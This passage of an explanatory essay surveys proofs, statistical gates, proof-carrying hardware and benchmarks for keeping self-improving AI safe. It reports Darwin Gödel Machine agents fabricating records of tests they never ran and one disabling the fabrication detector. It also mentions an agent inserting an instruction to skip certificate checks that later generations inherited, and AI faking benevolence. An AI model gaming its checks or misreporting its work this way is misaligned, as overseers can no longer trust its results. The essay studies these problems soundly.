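Scrivens finds that this severely limits a classifier, a gate that measures some features of an upgrade and predicts whether it is safe. He assumes that the features of safe and unsafe upgrades overlap, so that any rule that accepts some safe upgrades also accepts some unsafe ones. He proves that if δₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ, with p above 1, a classifier will accept only a finite number of safe upgrades on average, even if the series never ends. The proof requires a fairly ordinary kind of overlap, such as that between two bell curves. But if δₙ shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/(n ln² n),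 the total risk is still finite, and the best classifier may be able to meet both conditions.

Even in that case, the classifier makes slow progress. Scrivens considers a million upgrades with a total risk budget of 1, where the features of safe and unsafe upgrades follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. The best policy divides the budget evenly, allowing a risk of one in a million per upgrade. The classifier's threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe upgrade, or 3.75 above the average safe one. Only about 87 safe upgrades in a million score that high.

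Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies safety mathematically, but he gets that number by assuming that the verifier accepts half of all safe upgrades. His risk budget is also generous. If every proposal were unsafe, a gate with this budget would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.01, which keeps that chance to about 1%, the same formula gives the classifier about 2 safe upgrades in a million.

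The result also depends heavily on the gap of one standard deviation. If the overlap comes only from noisy measurements, averaging 100 independent ones would widen the gap to ten standard deviations, and the classifier could accept nearly every safe upgrade at the original risk. But testing can't help if safe and unsafe systems give the same results on every available test. Yampolskiy and Fox warned of such a case, in which an AI might fake a benevolent disposition.

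Scrivens's verifier avoids the problem by accepting only small changes to an already verified system. Suppose that a robot's controller keeps it at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and that changing the controller's settings by one unit moves the robot's path by at most 4 metres. Any change smaller than half a unit is then safe, because it moves the path by less than 2 metres. In general, the verifier accepts changes smaller than m/L, where m is the safety margin and L is the most that a one-unit change can alter the behaviour. No unsafe change is that small, so the overlap disappears.

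But all the accepted upgrades stay near the original system. Once the system needs to move further away, someone has to verify a new starting point. Scrivens also counts every safe change as useful, whether or not it makes the system better.

He tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable settings added. He counted a changed version of the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below 32.6. The model's perplexity before the changes was 16.3. All 50 changes he tested inside the accepted region were safe. The gate would have rejected the 100 changes he tested outside that region, but 92 of them were also safe. He estimated that the gate accepts about 35% of safe changes overall.

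Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied it by five for safety, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being high enough. He has fully proved bounds only for systems with up to 17,408 settings. More importantly, the test verified only that the model still predicted text reasonably well. A model could keep its perplexity low and still start giving dangerous advice. To verify a model's values in the same way, someone would first have to define them as precisely as perplexity.

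### From proofs to benchmarks

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving system that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof search, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The proof starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its surroundings and its utility function. If the axioms are true, every rewrite the machine makes will increase its expected utility. But it may make very few rewrites, because nobody could find a proof for most useful changes to a complicated program. The Löbian obstacle also applies when a proof would have to rely on what the rewritten machine will itself prove.

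In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement for proof and built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its changes on programming benchmarks instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with code and tools for editing software. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, shows it records of tasks it failed, and has it modify its own code. The new agent then attempts the benchmark tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. It doesn't have to outscore its parent, since a weaker agent may lead to a stronger one later.

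Scores rose substantially even though the check on each upgrade proves nothing. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

Some of the system's agents also produced false records of tests they had never run. When the researchers began scoring agents on avoiding such fabrications, one got a perfect score by disabling the means of detecting them. Because the agents could edit the code that produced the evidence, a better score no longer indicated better behaviour.

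The Darwin Gödel Machine left the underlying language model unchanged, so it provides little evidence about whether a system's goals survive when it rewrites all of itself. Later systems mostly keep this restriction and check upgrades more strictly. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe several in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. HarnessX checks whether a new version fails at tasks the old one could do. Self-Harness accepts a new version only if its total improves on at least one of two sets of tasks and declines on neither. MOSS prompts the user for approval and can restore the previous version if the new one malfunctions.

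Cai and colleagues also answer Yudkowsky's arithmetic statistically. Their gate accepts an upgrade only if its measured gains on failed tasks outweigh both the possible losses on other tasks and the uncertainty in the measurements. The designers give each decision a small probability of error, chosen so that these probabilities add up to a fixed total. With a total of 1%, there is a 99% chance that every accepted upgrade is a real improvement, even if the errors are not independent.

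Limiting the total error probability to 1% over 1,000 upgrades allows 0.001% for each upgrade. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, measuring an average score to within five percentage points takes about 740 test tasks for a 5% chance of error and about 2,440 for a 0.001% chance, or only 3.3 times as many. The number of tasks needed rises much faster as the system approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are smaller and harder to tell from measurement error. At some point the gate can no longer confirm any improvement.

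The guarantee holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks users will bring, and it covers only average performance. An upgrade that did slightly better on most tasks but caused a disaster on one in a million could raise the average, and the gate would correctly pass it as an improvement.

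## Whether a proof could cover a real AI system

Unlike a statistical gate, which relies on averages, a proof can cover every case that somebody has described mathematically, but no others. So besides valid logic, proving a real AI system safe requires a specification (an exact statement of what "safe" means), a model of the world that is accurate enough, and a running system that matches the one in the proof.

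### Where a valid proof can fail

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to recommend drug doses. Its engineers have proved that it never recommends more of a drug than the maximum for the patient's weight.

The specification may leave something out. Two drugs can each be harmless at the permitted dose but cause internal bleeding when taken together. The assistant can recommend both without breaking the rule. The engineers could add a rule about combinations, but it would cover only the combinations they know to be dangerous.

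The proof's model of the world may be wrong. The proof assumes that the record gives the patient's weight in kilograms. If a nurse enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds, the assistant treats the weight as 154 kg and allows 2.2 times the correct maximum dose. The proof is still valid, but it shows only that the dose is within the limit for a 154 kg patient.

The running system may not match the verified one. Even if engineers have verified the source code, a fault in the compiler that translates it into machine instructions, or a failing memory chip, can change what the computer does.

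Self-improvement makes all of this harder. If a later generation of the assistant starts planning operations, a definition of harm written for doses no longer covers what it does. The engineers' model then has to include more of the world. The new system may also run on hardware that an earlier generation designed.

### Early doubts

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who was trying to build AGI, doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible. He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, while a real computer obeys the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis raised a different difficulty, which Yampolskiy (2015) reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The top-level parts of a self-improving system determine how the rest works, and no higher part can judge whether a change to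 them is good.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, accepted in 2013 that nobody can be completely certain that formal reasoning contains no errors. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) quotes Muehlhauser's warning against reading terms such as "provable safety" as a 100% guarantee. On this view, a proof is very strong evidence about one part of the problem. The hospital's engineers could be almost certain of their logic and still have good reason to worry about the patient records.

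Muehlhauser's reply answers Goertzel's doubt only if the remaining uncertainty is small. The difficulty de Garis raises is less serious if an outside examiner can judge the top-level parts, although the examiner still needs a standard to judge them by.

### Questioning a stronger machine

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) accepts a small chance of error from the start. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and the prover says one wallet is red and the other green. The verifier hides the wallets, switches them or not at random, and asks which is which. A prover who saw no difference would have to guess, and would get 20 answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts.

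Carlson wants people to question the first AGI in this way, and each generation to question the next. With enough questions, the chance of a wrong verdict could fall to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per generation. The total risk over a billion generations would then be less than one in a billion billion, which would solve the problem of small risks adding up.

The test works for the wallets because a simple random trial exposes a false claim. To use it for safety, someone has to express safety as a mathematical property that a similar trial can check. Carlson suggests encoding the rules that govern an AI's behaviour as prime numbers, so that verifiers can use methods from number theory, but acknowledges that other properties will need other representations. Carlson calls the result a "weak proof" because the field has no precise definition of safety. The tiny error rate applies to the encoded property, which may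 leave out the behaviour that matters.

### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building safety checks into the machines that an AI would have to use. (Omohundro is the researcher whose argument about goal protection had given Yampolskiy and Fox hope.) They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification, and secure hardware runs the program only if the proof is valid. The AI that wrote the program wouldn't need to be trustworthy. Drones and DNA synthesis machines could apply similar checks before acting.

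Tegmark and Omohundro expect the verified programs to be ordinary code, because they think neural networks are too messy inside. A network would discover a method, and other tools would turn that method into code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from the network, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly.

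Addition has an exact specification, unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's example, "don't drive humanity extinct". They want people to write the specifications with AI's help and suggest starting with easier ones, such as a guarantee that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a general framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

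Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have checked its account of causes and effects, and at level 4 someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications have a similar scale, from none to a complete account of what people might want in any situation.

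People are hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The hospital's engineers could assume that a nurse might enter a weight in either unit and require a safe dose in both cases. The assistant would then have to ask for confirmation or recommend a lower dose, which could delay treatment or make it less effective.

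The framework also allows for errors in the model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof of safety over n steps means the real system stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is one in 10,000, a proof covering a year would guarantee only about a 42% chance of staying safe. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore need either very accurate models or guarantees that cover short periods.

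Defining harm is also difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm may depend on obscure facts about the world. Engineers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that nobody will obtain strong guarantees of this kind in the near term, because proofs are about symbols and the worst AI threats involve the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about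 40%.

Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson compares this with the 36 trillion cells of a human body, which a model might have to follow for years to predict the effects of a new virus.

A commenter objected that this attacks a proposal nobody made. A DNA synthesis machine that can't make certain known pathogens would be useful, and proving that it can't doesn't require simulating a human body. But this narrower guarantee wouldn't cover a new pathogen, and an AI able to design one is among the dangers that worry people most.

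Omohundro replied under Dickson's post with the usual point that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. He also argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary life. Another commenter answered that physicists still rely on measurements to explain how water freezes, because they cannot work it out from the fundamental laws alone.

A third commenter accepted Omohundro's point about design but distinguished two kinds of guarantee. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because that proof would have to cover everything the program might affect. A safety proof for a powerful AI would have to be of the second kind.

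Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model accurate enough for an attacker's one plan is not enough for a verifier, whose model has to cover every plan. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that people can check them.

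Dickson is right that engineers get estimates about physical systems, but underrates their value. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders could learn from the collapses, and developers may not be able to learn from a superintelligent system's failure in the same way.

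### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024 Omohundro reported a forecast that AI would match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. AI systems have since gone well beyond that level. Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was labour. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that formal verification is still rare in working software because it takes so much expert effort. An AI can now search for the proof instead.

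A proof checker is also harder to cheat than a set of tests, as Dalrymple pointed out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), because the program has to be correct in all cases. The agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine could invent test results, but a sound checker would have rejected an invalid proof.

Even if proofs are easy to produce, it can be hard to specify what to prove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that when AI systems translate plain-language requirements into formal ones, they usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. For example, a system could translate "never recommend a dangerous combination" into "never recommend a combination on this list" and leave the list empty. It would then be easy to prove that the system meets the formal requirement, but the proof would be worthless because the requirement rules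 nothing out.

The survey also covers a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. Blocking most of the agents' unsafe actions did not reliably make their tasks end safely. For instance, an agent might cancel a customer's flight before a safety rule stops it from booking another. The customer would then be stranded even though every action the agent took had passed its check.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest investment in these methods among the programmes described here. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, launched by Dalrymple, originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

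In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to pay a dedicated team to develop AI for this work, because it expected general models to acquire the necessary skills. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure.

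This is a sensible use of proofs that are easy to produce, because security often has an exact specification. It could also help contain a dangerous AI. But a proof that a firewall works doesn't show whether the AI that wrote it has good goals, or whether its successor will. Ammann acknowledges that as proving becomes easier, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

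### Small changes that people can undo

Some researchers would rather do without a proof of the whole system. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who work on systems that program themselves, argued that experiment was the only tractable way to develop them. Bas Steunebrink, a colleague of theirs, favoured small, reversible changes that the system tests as it gains experience. Such a system doesn't need a complete world model, because it can find out whether a change works by trying it in the world.

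Small changes also make it easier to find the cause of a failure. But reinstalling last week's version of the hospital's assistant would not undo an overdose it had already caused. Tests may also miss some faults. Yampolskiy warned in 2015 that errors with no visible effect on performance could build up over generations until the system misjudged its own successors. The approach therefore suits systems whose mistakes are visible and survivable, and becomes less reliable as systems become more powerful.

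### How Yampolskiy changed his mind

In 2015 Yampolskiy still hoped for a proof that an AI keeps its original goals. He pointed out that a proof applies only to particular source code, so a self-improving system would need a new proof after every rewrite. But he suspected that proving slightly altered code safe would be easier than starting from scratch.

By 2016 Yampolskiy was arguing that complete verification is impossible even in theory. Someone has to check the proof, someone else has to check the checker, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops with a human, whom nobody can verify. More checking makes an error less likely but never rules it out. He admitted that this applied to his own paper too, which was "not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

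This matters if even a tiny risk is unacceptable, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (the co-author is a joke about Microsoft's spellchecker). Ordinary computer security can tolerate some successful attacks, they write, but a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance to recover. They also claim as a theorem that every security system eventually fails, but this is a generalization from history.

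Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, went further and called the control problem "not solvable". He collects impossibility results from many fields. Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, so there may be no satisfactory way to combine everyone's values into one specification. But a specification can be much narrower, such as a rule against killing people, which doesn't require agreement on everything else.

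Yampolskiy also responds to the argument that designers can avoid Rice's theorem by building a system they can verify. He estimates from conference attendance that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. He calculates that even if they were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI. Otherwise, the first AGI would be one that nobody had designed for verification. This is a reasonable worry about who will build AGI, but it doesn't show that building a verifiable one is impossible. A law or a change of priorities could also alter the odds.

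The paper contains the best objection to its main claim. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy also writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence", which is hard to reconcile with calling it unsolvable.

He also argues that people cannot predict an AI more intelligent than themselves. Carlson replies that a weaker verifier can still predict some kinds of behaviour. For example, a programmer who cannot predict a chess program's next move can prove that the move will be legal.

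Since every checker needs another to check it, a proof can't make safety certain, but Muehlhauser had already given up on certainty. The risk could still be very small, and the part that comes from a faulty checker need not grow with each generation. Gaps in the specification and the world model are more serious, because they can widen whenever a new generation does something new. Yampolskiy's practical case is therefore stronger than his case for impossibility.

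Yampolskiy has kept to the stronger conclusion, and he titled his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He had already made the comparison to a perpetual motion machine from his 2026 interview in the 2015 paper, but there he used it to question whether a system could keep raising its own intelligence at all.

### Checks in use in 2026

Tegmark wants governments to ban AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds, much as they ban untested drugs. ARIA's retreat from the gatekeeper plan suggests that such an international rule is not close. When Dalrymple and colleagues surveyed practice in 2024, developers relied on independent testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic's voluntary AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, match precautions to how dangerous a system's abilities are.

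Builders of self-improving systems mostly rely on tests too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a fault passed from one generation to the next. In a system called Hyperagents, one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. Researchers gave the system tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had confirmed, and the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

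Pu and colleagues also warn that when a system changes how it improves itself, earlier verification may no longer apply. In the studies they reviewed, researchers who tested such changes paid more attention to gains in ability than to whether safety constraints held and people could still intervene.
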